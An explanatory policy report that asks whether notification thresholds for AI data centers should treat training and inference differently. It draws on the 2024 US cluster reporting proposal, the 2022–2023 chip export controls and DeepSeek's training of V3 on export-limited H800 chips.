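# Should notification thresholds for AI data centers distinguish training from inference?

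## What a notification threshold measures, and how training differs from inference

A notification threshold is the size or other measure above which the owner of a planned or existing facility must report it to an authority. For AI data centers, the buildings that house the chips on which AI models run, the threshold may be set in megawatts, chips or arithmetic operations per second. Notification is weaker than a permit because the owner must tell the authority that a facility exists or soon will, but remains free to build it. Some would set a higher threshold for sites that run finished models (inference) than for sites that make new ones (training). That works only if someone can tell the two apart before a site opens, since the purpose of advance notice is early warning.

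Public records are a poor substitute for such notices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposed international agreements, reports that the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch worked from permits, company documents and satellite images, and looked only for large sites. Operators disclose so little that *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) needed a statistical model of infrastructure signals just to estimate which data centers are AI-oriented, and it counted mixed-use sites among them.

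### A planned site of 100 megawatts

The usual unit for comparing sites is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. By that estimate, a company that has bought land and signed a contract for 100 MW of grid power is planning a site with the capacity of about 100,000 H100s, or roughly 10^20 operations per second (FLOP/s). One of the proposals they compare sets its threshold at 16 H100s.

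FLOP/s measures the speed of a cluster, which is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one task. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, lists 10^26 FLOP as the level above which a since-revoked US executive order required developers to report a model. The 100 MW site could perform that many operations in about 12 days at its theoretical peak, or in a month if the software kept the chips at 40 percent of peak, so a regulator would want to know about it.

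Its capacity can only be estimated, though, until the owner picks a chip. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater data center near Atlanta, gives about 140 kW for a rack of up to 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At that rate, 100 MW could power roughly 700 racks and 50,000 chips, or fewer after subtracting the power used for cooling. Each of those chips does more work than an H100, so the two estimates are consistent, but they show that a figure in megawatts, which the owner knows first, only loosely determines computing capacity.

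At this stage, the owner could truthfully tell an authority about the location, the power contract, the buildings and the cooling plant, but the chips are less certain. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of cloud, Scott Guthrie, showed visitors around Fairwater. Dwarkesh Patel recorded the tour in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. One hall still had no racks. Nadella explained that Nvidia's coming chips would need such different power density and cooling that he did not want to build everything to one specification. The company behind a site can also change. The analyst Dylan Patel told Nadella that Microsoft had let go of sites it had meant to lease, and that rivals had then taken them.

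Nadella said the site would be used for training, inference and generating data, and not "only for one workload forever". An owner with a signed contract to serve customers could honestly give a firmer answer. A large cloud company will often have to say that it has not decided, or that it will decide week by week.

### What the two kinds of work ask of the hardware

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is any computation that changes the parameters. The program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error in the outputs, and calculates what small change to each parameter would reduce that error. The list of these changes is called the gradient. The program applies them, then repeats the process with the next batch.

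Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and it uses very large datasets. Post-training covers later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model generates many attempts, a scorer grades them, and the program updates the parameters based on the scores, so much of the computing consists of running the model. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, for customers or for the developer itself. The parameters stay fixed during inference, and the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

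Training needs more memory than inference. To run a model, the chips must hold each parameter once, plus working data for every conversation in progress. To train it, they must also hold a gradient for each parameter and, with common optimizers, two running averages of past gradients. That is four numbers per parameter instead of one, and training must also keep intermediate results from every layer. One training copy of a model therefore takes more chips than one serving copy, although a popular service runs many serving copies.

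The larger difference is in what the chips send each other over the interconnect, the network between chips, servers or groups of servers. Engineers measure an interconnect by how much data it moves per second. Suppose one copy of a model occupies 64 chips and the site has 64,000. In data parallelism, the site runs a thousand copies side by side on different examples, so each copy computes a different gradient. If each copy applied only its own gradient, the site would soon hold a thousand different models, so at each step the copies exchange gradients, average them and all make the same correction. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and in the standard method no copy can begin the next step until the average arrives.

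When the same thousand groups serve users instead, one copy of the model can answer a question about tax in Lisbon while another writes code for someone in Ohio, and the two copies don't have to exchange any data.

Two further methods divide a single copy of the model among several chips. Tensor parallelism splits the tables of numbers inside each layer, so that each chip computes part of the layer's result. The chips have to combine those parts at every layer, which takes the fastest links available and usually keeps the group within one rack or a few. Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different chips, which pass intermediate results, called activations, from one to the next, and this creates less traffic than tensor parallelism. Inference uses both methods too, because a large model does not fit on one chip, but only training needs to exchange gradients between copies.

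Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a large training run links thousands of chips, while efficient inference needs linked groups of dozens to the low hundreds. Based on this difference, they propose grouping chips into pods, for example of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a deliberately slow connection to everything outside. That connection would have enough bandwidth to carry tokens but not gradients.

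Newer hardware makes this distinction somewhat less clear. In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for the two jobs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The trade site Techzine explains the split in *Google presents TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips; splits training and inference*: training needs maximum computing power, scale and bandwidth, while inference needs quick responses, more memory and efficient communication among large numbers of chips. The last requirement fits badly with the idea that inference can do without a good network. According to Amin Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google doubled the link bandwidth of the inference chip to suit mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many sub-networks that may sit on different chips. An inference pod, as he describes it, has 1,152 chips (four to a board, eight boards to a group, 36 groups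 to a pod), several times the number that Scher and Thiergart, two years earlier, thought inference needed. A training pod of the 8t is still larger, with 9,600 chips, but Vahdat adds that "both chips can run various workloads".

A data center's location is an unreliable guide to whether it is used for training or inference. Training can go wherever power is cheap, whereas a chatbot benefits from being near its users. Dylan Patel suggested to Nadella that distance matters less as AI tasks stretch from seconds to hours. Nadella agreed, but noted that under data-residency law, a site in Texas may be excellent for training and still be unable to serve European customers. A remote location might therefore suggest training, but the site could equally be serving users who do not mind waiting.

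### Declared use, interconnect and size

The 100 MW site's capability is what it could do with its power, space and chips after any feasible changes. Its configuration is what it can do as currently wired, and its current use is what it is running now. Software can change the current use quickly. Microsoft, for example, describes a network between its sites that allows "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads". Changing the configuration may require new switches and cables. Capability stays roughly the same until someone adds power or replaces the chips.

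The three candidate markers of training capacity describe different things. One is declared use, which is what the operator says a facility is or will be used for. It comes closest to the distinction a split rule draws, but it is also the easiest to change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of checking it into confirming that the declared uses are as described and ruling out undeclared uses of the same data center. An operator can pass the first test with a genuine inference service and still be training on other chips in the same data center.

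The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives a fairly optimistic assessment, listing the allocation of computing to training or inference among the properties that can be verified today or in the near future. Baker and colleagues expect monitoring devices on or beside the chips to remain open to circumvention until research has made substantial progress. Until then, verification would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. However, they are considering determined states, and a domestic regulator checking an ordinary company has an easier job.

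There is little evidence that electricity use can distinguish training from inference, though it would be a convenient way to do so. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), a study of grid connections, models training, inference and mixed sites with three different load curves, but it generated all three with software because measured curves were unavailable. Microsoft also smooths the power swings of large jobs to protect the grid, partly by running filler work when power use drops, which removes some of the pattern an observer would look for.

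The interconnect, the network that links a data center's chips, helps show whether a site is configured for large training runs. Such runs need a lot of physical equipment. Guthrie said that one Fairwater building had almost as much optical equipment as all of Microsoft's Azure data centers had two and a half years earlier. Inside a rack at Fairwater, each chip can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second. Between racks, each chip still gets 800 gigabits per second, or a tenth of a terabyte, on a single network that can connect hundreds of thousands of chips. An owner whose plans include such a network has paid for the ability to train, and the plans for a site of separate pods with low-bandwidth links between them would look different. The network is weaker evidence that the owner will use the site for training, because a company may buy it to keep its options open. Microsoft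 says that it built Fairwater "with fungibility in mind".

The size of the cluster on one site is a marker of capability. It is the simplest of the three to document, and it stays the same when plans for the site change. Koopmanschap and Barten start from capability, on the principle that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement should be controlled, whatever it is currently used for. Size does not show which large sites are used for training. It also misses training spread over several smaller sites, which Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume will become practical with little loss of efficiency. They call this assumption pessimistic and conclude from it that rules must also cover small data centers.

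Before a site operates, an authority can examine only plans, designs and statements of intent. Declared use is weak evidence at that stage because it is a forecast by a party with an interest in the answer. Network drawings are better evidence, if they exist by then. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would have covered clusters that a company intended to develop within the next six months. An owner has probably ordered chips and switches by that point, but may not have done so when construction begins. Earlier notice therefore gives the authority more time but less evidence to examine.

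A rule can avoid this problem by requiring notice of an activity instead of a building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require states to report every training run above a set size before it starts. This gives less advance warning than notice of construction, and it requires a way to detect unreported runs.

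### Why anyone wants a split

Reducing paperwork is the plainest reason to treat training and inference differently, but it is a weak one on its own, at least for the largest owners. The Bureau estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year across about 15 companies, or some 333 hours each. Two trade associations, in SIIA (2024) and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), replied that quarterly reports would take far longer. Neither asked for a separate inference threshold. They wanted reports once or twice a year. CCIA also wanted a short confirmation to suffice for clusters already reported, and a list of exempt activities, because it found the definition of "training" unclear. These changes would reduce the work for training and inference sites alike. The hours also look small beside the cost of a 100 MW building.

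Confidentiality is a better reason. Someone who reads a notice describing a site's chips, network and purpose can learn a good deal about a company's commercial plans, and companies keep even smaller details secret. On the Fairwater tour, Guthrie would not say how many racks were in a hall or how many halls were in the building. CCIA asked the Bureau to state that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, SIIA asked it to clarify whether they would be, and both objected to sending them by email. A higher threshold for inference sites would keep some of these plans out of government files, so a breach of those files could not expose them.

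Regulators also have limited attention. SIIA warned that collecting too much data could reduce the value of all of it. Scher and Thiergart argue that a rule for every data center above 5 MW would monitor too much, and they would first exclude sites that can't do a large training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting scheme that would initially cover only large training runs, to spare smaller entities. If new dangers come mostly from new models, an official with a hundred notices to read should start with those from sites where developers train new models.

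That premise is open to dispute. *Beyond Training* finds that the threshold regimes it surveys impose duties based on training compute but not inference compute, and it regards this as a gap. It argues that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 FLOP of training in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. On that view, a large inference site deserves notice even if no training happens there.

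### Four rules for the same site

Suppose the ordinary threshold is 50 MW and the higher one for inference is 200 MW. Both figures are invented for this example. Four possible rules would then treat the 100 MW site as follows.

| Rule | What the owner must do | What the authority relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One capacity threshold for all | Give notice | Power or chip count |
| Higher threshold for declared inference sites | Give notice only if the declared use includes training | The owner's word, until someone inspects |
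| Higher threshold for sites physically unable to train efficiently | Give notice unless the network keeps the chips in separate pods | Network design, then inspection of the finished site |
| One threshold plus a duty to report changes | Give notice, then report changes of use or network | Power or chip count, then the owner's updates |

Under the third rule, a site between 50 and 200 MW owes no notice if its design qualifies, so nobody outside the company would see the design that earned the exemption. The authority could require owners to file their network plans to claim the exemption, but the added paperwork and disclosure would remove part of the benefit of separating training from inference.

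The fourth rule needs a workable definition of a change. A cloud company that reassigns its chips every day cannot report each reassignment, and officials could not read all the reports if it did. The rule would have to require reports only for rarer events, such as the first large training run at a site declared for inference, or a new fast link between pods.

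## The United States cluster reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

The United States has come closer than any other country to a notification threshold written for AI clusters. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring two kinds of reports. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models would report their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" would report its location and total computing power.

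The order left the technical definition of such a cluster to the Secretary but set an interim one (Federal Register, 2023). The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and together have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast enough link to machine B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C have no direct link.

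The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule with a definition that left out the single-site condition, raised the network figure to 300 Gbit/s, and set the capacity at more than 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity" (Federal Register, 2024). Sparsity is a feature of Nvidia's chips that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the advertised speed. The Bureau did not want owners to use the doubled figure.

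| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | No condition |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second "for training AI" | More than 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity" |
| What the owner reports | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one, or planning to within six months |
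| Schedule | Left to the Secretary | Every quarter |

A company covered by the proposal would have emailed the Bureau on four fixed dates a year. On April 15, for example, it would have listed everything it planned to do up to October 15. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

How much warning the rule gave depended on when a company made and carried out its plans. A company due to take over a cluster on October 10 would have reported it in April, almost six months ahead. If the date were October 20, the plan would have fallen outside April's window, and the company would have reported it in July. A company that decided in late July to buy an existing cluster and owned it by the end of September would have reported the purchase only afterwards. MIRI (2024), the institute that later wrote the draft treaty, asked the Bureau to close this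 gap by requiring a prompt report, for example within a business week, whenever a company departed from its stated plans. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a think tank's comment, contains a similar request.

### How large a cluster the rule would have covered

At 16-bit precision, it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach the 10^20 threshold. The chip is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so about 50,500 are enough. Neither the order nor the proposal specified a precision. An owner of 60,000 H100s would have been well under the threshold at 16 bits (5.9 × 10^19) and over it at 8 bits (1.2 × 10^20).

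The 100 MW site described earlier, if it held 100,000 H100s, would have had a capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, about 1 percent below the reporting threshold. SIIA and CCIA both asked the Bureau for a consistent way to measure compute and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both groups were mainly concerned with measuring training runs, but cluster owners needed the same guidance.

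The order and the proposal also required a report of any training run above 10^26 operations. A cluster at the capacity threshold could finish such a run in about 29 days at 40 percent of its peak speed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, thought the capacity threshold might be too high. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the institute's comment on the proposal, Chaudhry (2024) calculated that the cluster could finish the run in 11 days, assuming peak speed throughout. He suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate, since that is the speed, to the nearest order of magnitude, needed to finish the run in a quarter of a year.

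At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, a run of that length takes about 32,000 H100s, less than a third of the number in the definition. A developer could therefore carry out a reportable training run on a cluster too small to report. The Bureau would still have learned of the run, but it would not have been separately notified of the cluster.

The Bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide, given that the Bureau had surveyed the industry more than seven months earlier. It may have been unsure whether any firms had crossed the thresholds, since it also wrote that the threshold for training runs exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

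### What "for AI training" means

Suppose two companies each buy 110,000 H100s and connect them with a 400 Gbit/s network, one to train models and the other only to serve users. Whether both have to report depends on what "for AI training" means.

The words could be an instruction for rating hardware. A chip's top speed depends on the precision of the numbers, and the fastest formats on newer chips are better suited to inference than to training. On this hardware reading, the owner must use a speed the chips could reach in training. Both clusters then rate at 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second, and both companies must report. On the purpose reading, the words describe what the capacity is for, so only the company that intends to train must report.

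The wording favors the hardware reading. "For AI training" follows "theoretical maximum", which is a property of machines regardless of how they are used. The next two words, "without sparsity", are also about how to rate a chip. In the notice, the Bureau said it wanted information from companies that were developing advanced models, companies that planned to, and companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" them. The Bureau would not have needed to include the last group if only declared training mattered.

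That explanation does not rule out the purpose reading, because a company with the necessary hardware might be a cloud provider that rents it to developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, describes the firms covered as AI developers and cloud companies that "provide compute to AI model developers". A cloud company whose customers only ran finished models would not fit that description.

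The Bureau's list of follow-up questions also gives the purpose reading some support. It covered training plans, possession of model parameters, safety tests, and other risks from models, but had no separate topic for the cluster itself. The owner of a site used only for inference would have had little to report about training, but would still have had to answer the question about parameters, since a site cannot serve a model without holding a copy of its parameters.

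California's legislature avoided the problem in a bill it passed a few weeks before the Bureau published its proposal. The bill, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces, used the same capacity figure and the order's 100 Gbit/s, but defined a computing cluster as one that "can be used for training artificial intelligence". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, contains the same wording. A cluster bought for inference would meet that definition if its owner could also train on it.

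Other readers also treated the federal proposal as a test of capacity. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, another law firm's summary, gives the network speed and the number of operations but leaves out the reference to training. Chaudhry welcomed the proposal's reach beyond companies actively developing models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that opposed thresholds based on computing, described the clusters as "capable of running these models". Under that description, which covers inference, the reporting duty would have been broader still.

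MIRI's public comment came closest to the issue. MIRI asked the Bureau to have owners report the proportions of each cluster they used for training and for inference, along with an estimate of non-AI work. This request assumes that clusters used partly for inference would be reportable. MIRI acknowledged that cloud companies would have to know what their customers were doing. Neither MIRI nor the trade associations asked the Bureau which reading it intended, and the Bureau did not explain the words in its notice.

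The purpose reading would also have been hard to apply to a mixed site. The owner of 110,000 H100s could have declared that a tenth of them served users, counted the other 99,000 as training capacity, and arrived at 9.8 × 10^19, just below the threshold. The Bureau had no rule to prevent this. It also defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning. An inference site that fine-tuned a few models for customers each night would therefore have been doing some training, and its owner would have had to work out how much of the site was reportable.

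On balance the hardware reading is better, and under it the Bureau proposed one capacity threshold for both training and inference. This reading still allows a narrow exemption, because a site whose chips were all physically unable to train models would have no capacity "for AI training", and its owner would not have to report it. The exemption would not cover 110,000 H100s, because those chips can train models.

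### The network and the missing site condition

The Bureau gave no reason for raising the network figure from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) notes only that the proposed threshold was higher than the order's. The most likely explanation is the equipment on sale. Network links commonly run at 100, 200, 400 or 800 Gbit/s. By 2024, 100 Gbit/s was ordinary in large data centers with no AI chips, while servers built around H100s often had a 400 Gbit/s connection for each chip. A threshold of 300 Gbit/s falls between 200 and 400, and would mostly cover networks built for recent AI clusters.

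The change may also have been connected to the removal of the single-site condition. Without that condition, a threshold of 100 Gbit/s could have joined many of a cloud company's separate halls and buildings into one cluster, because the definition covered machines that were "transitively" connected. A higher threshold would join fewer of them. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the Bureau made one part of the definition stricter and another looser.

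The new figure would have exempted some large AI sites. Machines connected at 200 Gbit/s would not have counted as one cluster, however many chips the building held. Such a network could suit a company that only served users, and it would slow large training runs without necessarily preventing them. The Bureau had therefore included a test of configuration as well as size, although it had dropped an interconnect limit from its chip export rules the year before.

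The rule did not specify how to measure the 300 Gbit/s threshold. A server with eight chips, each with its own 200 Gbit/s port, has 1,600 Gbit/s in total. Its owner could report a speed below the threshold by counting one port, or far above it by counting the whole server.

Dropping the single-site condition would have had a clearer effect. Suppose a company has two data centers 20 miles apart, each with 60,000 H100s. Neither site reaches 10^20 at 16-bit precision, so the company would report nothing under the order. Under the proposal, the two sites could count as one cluster of 120,000 chips if a fast enough network joined them. Microsoft's links between its Fairwater sites show that such a connection is practical. The company might still object that a cable between cities is not "data center networking", a term the Bureau did not define.

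Because the rule counts linked sites together, a company with 95,000 H100s at its existing sites could cross the threshold by connecting a new building with 10,000 more. The building would be too small to require a report on its own, but the company would have to report the enlarged cluster before adding it. This prevents companies from avoiding the rule by dividing a large cluster among smaller sites. It also makes the rule less useful to an official who wants to know which planned buildings deserve attention, because the answer depends on everything else the owner has connected.

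Chaudhry preferred the order's definition, which requires a single site and a 100 Gbit/s network, for a proposed national registry that would list large chip clusters by location. To check owners' reports, he also wanted chip makers to report large sales and developers to name the hardware they had used for training.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security based the proposal on national defense. It wanted to know how many American companies could develop advanced models, whether the defense industry could use them, and how well companies protected them from theft and attack. The Bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau, as saying that reports would help the government understand the "capabilities and security" of the most advanced systems.

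There was good reason to ask cluster owners as well as developers because, as Chaudhry pointed out, companies that train models often do not own or directly control the chips they use. MIRI wanted cluster notices to include the number and type of chips, the network between them, planned expansions, and long-term electricity contracts, in addition to a location and a total. Reporting the electricity contracts would have helped with early warning, since a company may sign one long before the six months covered by the Bureau's schedule.

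MIRI supported the rule partly because it might help the government prevent or stop dangerous AI development. It also asked how an operator would shut down a cluster in an emergency, citing a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours. That concern applies equally to sites that train a dangerous model and sites that serve it.

Industry objected mainly to the frequency of reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year, and argued that the Bureau had underestimated the work because companies would have to consult the teams that run their computers, build and test models, forecast customer demand, and give legal advice. The forecasts are especially relevant to inference, because cloud companies decide how many chips to install partly by predicting how much their customers will use.

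Yearly reporting would not work with a six-month planning window. A company could report in January, buy a cluster in September, and not report it until the following January, months after buying it. Reports every six months would cover the whole year, but some would arrive just before a purchase. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted either schedule, while MIRI considered anything less frequent than every six months insufficient. The government could also have reduced the burden by asking less about models and keeping the cluster notice short.

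The Chamber and SIIA also asked whether owners had to keep reporting a cluster already in use. The Bureau had partly answered this in its notice, saying that a company with no changes could just confirm that nothing had changed. The draft regulation was less clear, because it provided for confirmations from companies with no "applicable activities", defined as large training runs and new clusters.

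This matters when an owner switches a cluster from inference to training, because the owner has not acquired, developed or come into possession of anything new. A training run above 10^26 operations is itself reportable, but the regulation does not clearly require a new notice for smaller runs, even when they occupy every chip.

The Center for Data Innovation raised the more basic objection that computing is a poor measure of risk, because a smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one. It proposed thresholds based on what models can do. Those may be a better way to choose models for scrutiny, but they cannot replace a threshold for planned clusters, because nobody can test the models that a data center will run two years from now.

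Enforcement would have been fairly weak for companies of this size. Mayer Brown notes that failure to report could lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster. The firm also expected the reports to inform later policy, possibly including licenses, which gave companies another reason to care about the rule.

### After the comment period

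Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, continued to list the proposal as neither enacted nor finalized.

The Bureau may still have the power to collect these reports, even though the revocation removed the instruction to do so. It had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for national defense, and on an older executive order that delegated that power to the Commerce Department. A later administration could probably propose a similar rule without new legislation.

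The January 2024 survey is therefore the closest thing to a trial of the order's cluster definition. The Bureau described the survey's recipients as companies developing or planning to develop advanced models, while Wilson Sonsini describes responses from developers and computing providers. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, so the public cannot learn from them how the Bureau treated a large cluster used only for inference.

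Federal policy then turned toward building data centers faster. A July 2025 order, summarized in AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), eases regulation and opens federal land to data centers. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the text of the order, directs the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had proposed collecting notices of large clusters, to arrange financial support for qualifying projects. That support could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

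California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, places duties on developers of large models instead of owners of clusters. As of October 2026, no federal or state rule appears to have replaced the Bureau's proposed requirement to report clusters based on their computing capacity.

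## US chip export controls and the interconnect limit dropped in 2023

From October 2022 until November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's main control on AI chips for China applied only to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. The Bureau later proposed a network speed threshold for clusters. The chip control is the best real-world test so far of interconnect speed as a legal marker, although it applied to single chips instead of data centers.

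### The limit of 600 gigabytes per second

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export chips that met both of two conditions, and the Bureau would normally refuse to grant one. The first condition was a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, counting all connections except those to working memory. The second was a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scored 4,800.

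This limit of 600 GB/s, or 4,800 Gbit/s, was 16 times the 300 Gbit/s that the Bureau later proposed for clusters. But the cluster figure concerned the network between machines, and only the links between chips inside one server ran anywhere near 600 GB/s. Nvidia's version of these links, NVLink, usually joined eight chips.

Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 scored about 15,800 and had links of 900 GB/s. Nvidia made exportable versions of both chips, the A800 and the H800, by slowing their links without reducing their processing speed for AI work. The Express Tribune gives the A800's transfer rate as 400 GB/s. In a report carried by Euronews (2022), Nvidia said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. A software lock would not have been enough, because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable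 to have" the restricted speed.

The A800 was on sale within about a month of the rule. At least two major Chinese server makers listed it, and one had previously advertised the same product with the A100. The H800 showed a larger gap in the control. Its processing score was more than three times the restricted level, but it still needed no license under these criteria.

### Why the Bureau removed the limit

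In October 2023, the Bureau took link speed out of the test. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes the change to public comments, recent technical developments, and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is more specific. The Bureau had learned that some unrestricted chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It did not name the A800 or H800 in that passage, but Fortune (2023) reported the new rule as a move against Nvidia's modified chips. (In one reply to a commenter, the Bureau wrote that it had kept the transfer-rate test. This appears to be a mistake, since the new criteria it describes contain no such test.)

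Under the new criteria, a processing score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a license. The Bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a score of only 1,600 needed a license if its density was at least 5.92. Without this measure, a buyer could have matched the combined power of restricted chips by buying a larger number of small data center chips. The Bureau was therefore now limiting the computing power a buyer could assemble, instead of how well the chips work together.

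The Bureau also set a notification threshold for chips slightly below these levels. Exporters had to notify the Bureau before the first shipment to China under a purchase order, and the Bureau and other agencies then had 25 days to object. This requirement was stricter than the notices proposed for data centers because an objection could stop the shipment.

The 2023 rule also gave some weight to purpose. It exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers if they scored below 4,800. Above 4,800, such chips, including powerful gaming chips, still required notice, but not a license. A chip's design and marketing are better evidence of purpose than a buyer's promise because officials can examine them before any sale.

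### How DeepSeek trained a model on slower links

The most detailed technical evidence on the old limit came out more than a year after the Bureau dropped it. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reports that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s.

Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost was about $5.6 million. This widely repeated figure leaves out the cost of DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

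These are the company's own numbers, but they are plausible. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an account by DeepSeek's engineers, puts training at about 250 billion operations per token, which implies 3.7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training. To finish in the reported time, the chips would have needed to average 39 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. That is a normal rate for a large training run, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high.

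The slower links were a problem for this model. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 sub-networks, or experts, and sends every token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips were constantly sending tokens to one another. The company found that without a workaround, communication would have taken about as long as computation.

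Its engineers made several changes:

- They avoided tensor parallelism during training, because it needs the fastest links, and relied on 16-way pipeline parallelism.
- They allowed each token to visit experts in at most four servers. The token crossed the network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server then passed it to the right chips. If a token's eight experts would otherwise have been in eight different servers, this halved the traffic.
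- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit numbers, which halved the volume of data in that direction.
- They wrote a schedule, called DualPipe, in which the chips compute on one batch while exchanging data for another. This hid most of the remaining delay, but it required a second copy of the parameters.

During training, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip still handled data transfers instead of calculations.

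DeepSeek also installed eight 400 Gbit/s network cards in each server, one per chip. Zhao and colleagues say these compensate for the slower NVLink, though many servers with full-speed H100s have the same cards. The 2022 limit applied to the chip as Nvidia sold it, and the buyer could design the rest of the cluster to make up for the slower connection.

DeepSeek did not publish a matching run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much the slower links hindered training. The links did not prevent DeepSeek from training a model that performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the company's own evaluations.

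The run was small, which limits what a data center regulator can learn from it. DeepSeek's cluster could perform about 2 × 10^18 operations per second, or 2 percent of the proposed US reporting threshold for clusters, and its pre-training run was about 4 percent of the reportable size. Workarounds that succeed on 2,000 chips might not succeed on 100,000. However, Zhao and colleagues write that the network design could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, and that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. The phrase is vague, but it suggests that chip supply limited the cluster more than link speed did.

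The limit was also mild. Nvidia slowed the links inside each server by a little over half, and the network between servers stayed at its usual speed. DeepSeek's success is good evidence against a limit at that level, but a rule that slowed the connections between groups of chips by a factor of hundreds or thousands would be much harder to overcome.

According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek also uses H800 clusters to serve V3 and its reasoning model R1, with units of 32 chips to process prompts and 144 chips to generate answers. An inspector who found H800s on 400 Gbit/s links could not tell from the equipment alone whether they were being used for training or inference.

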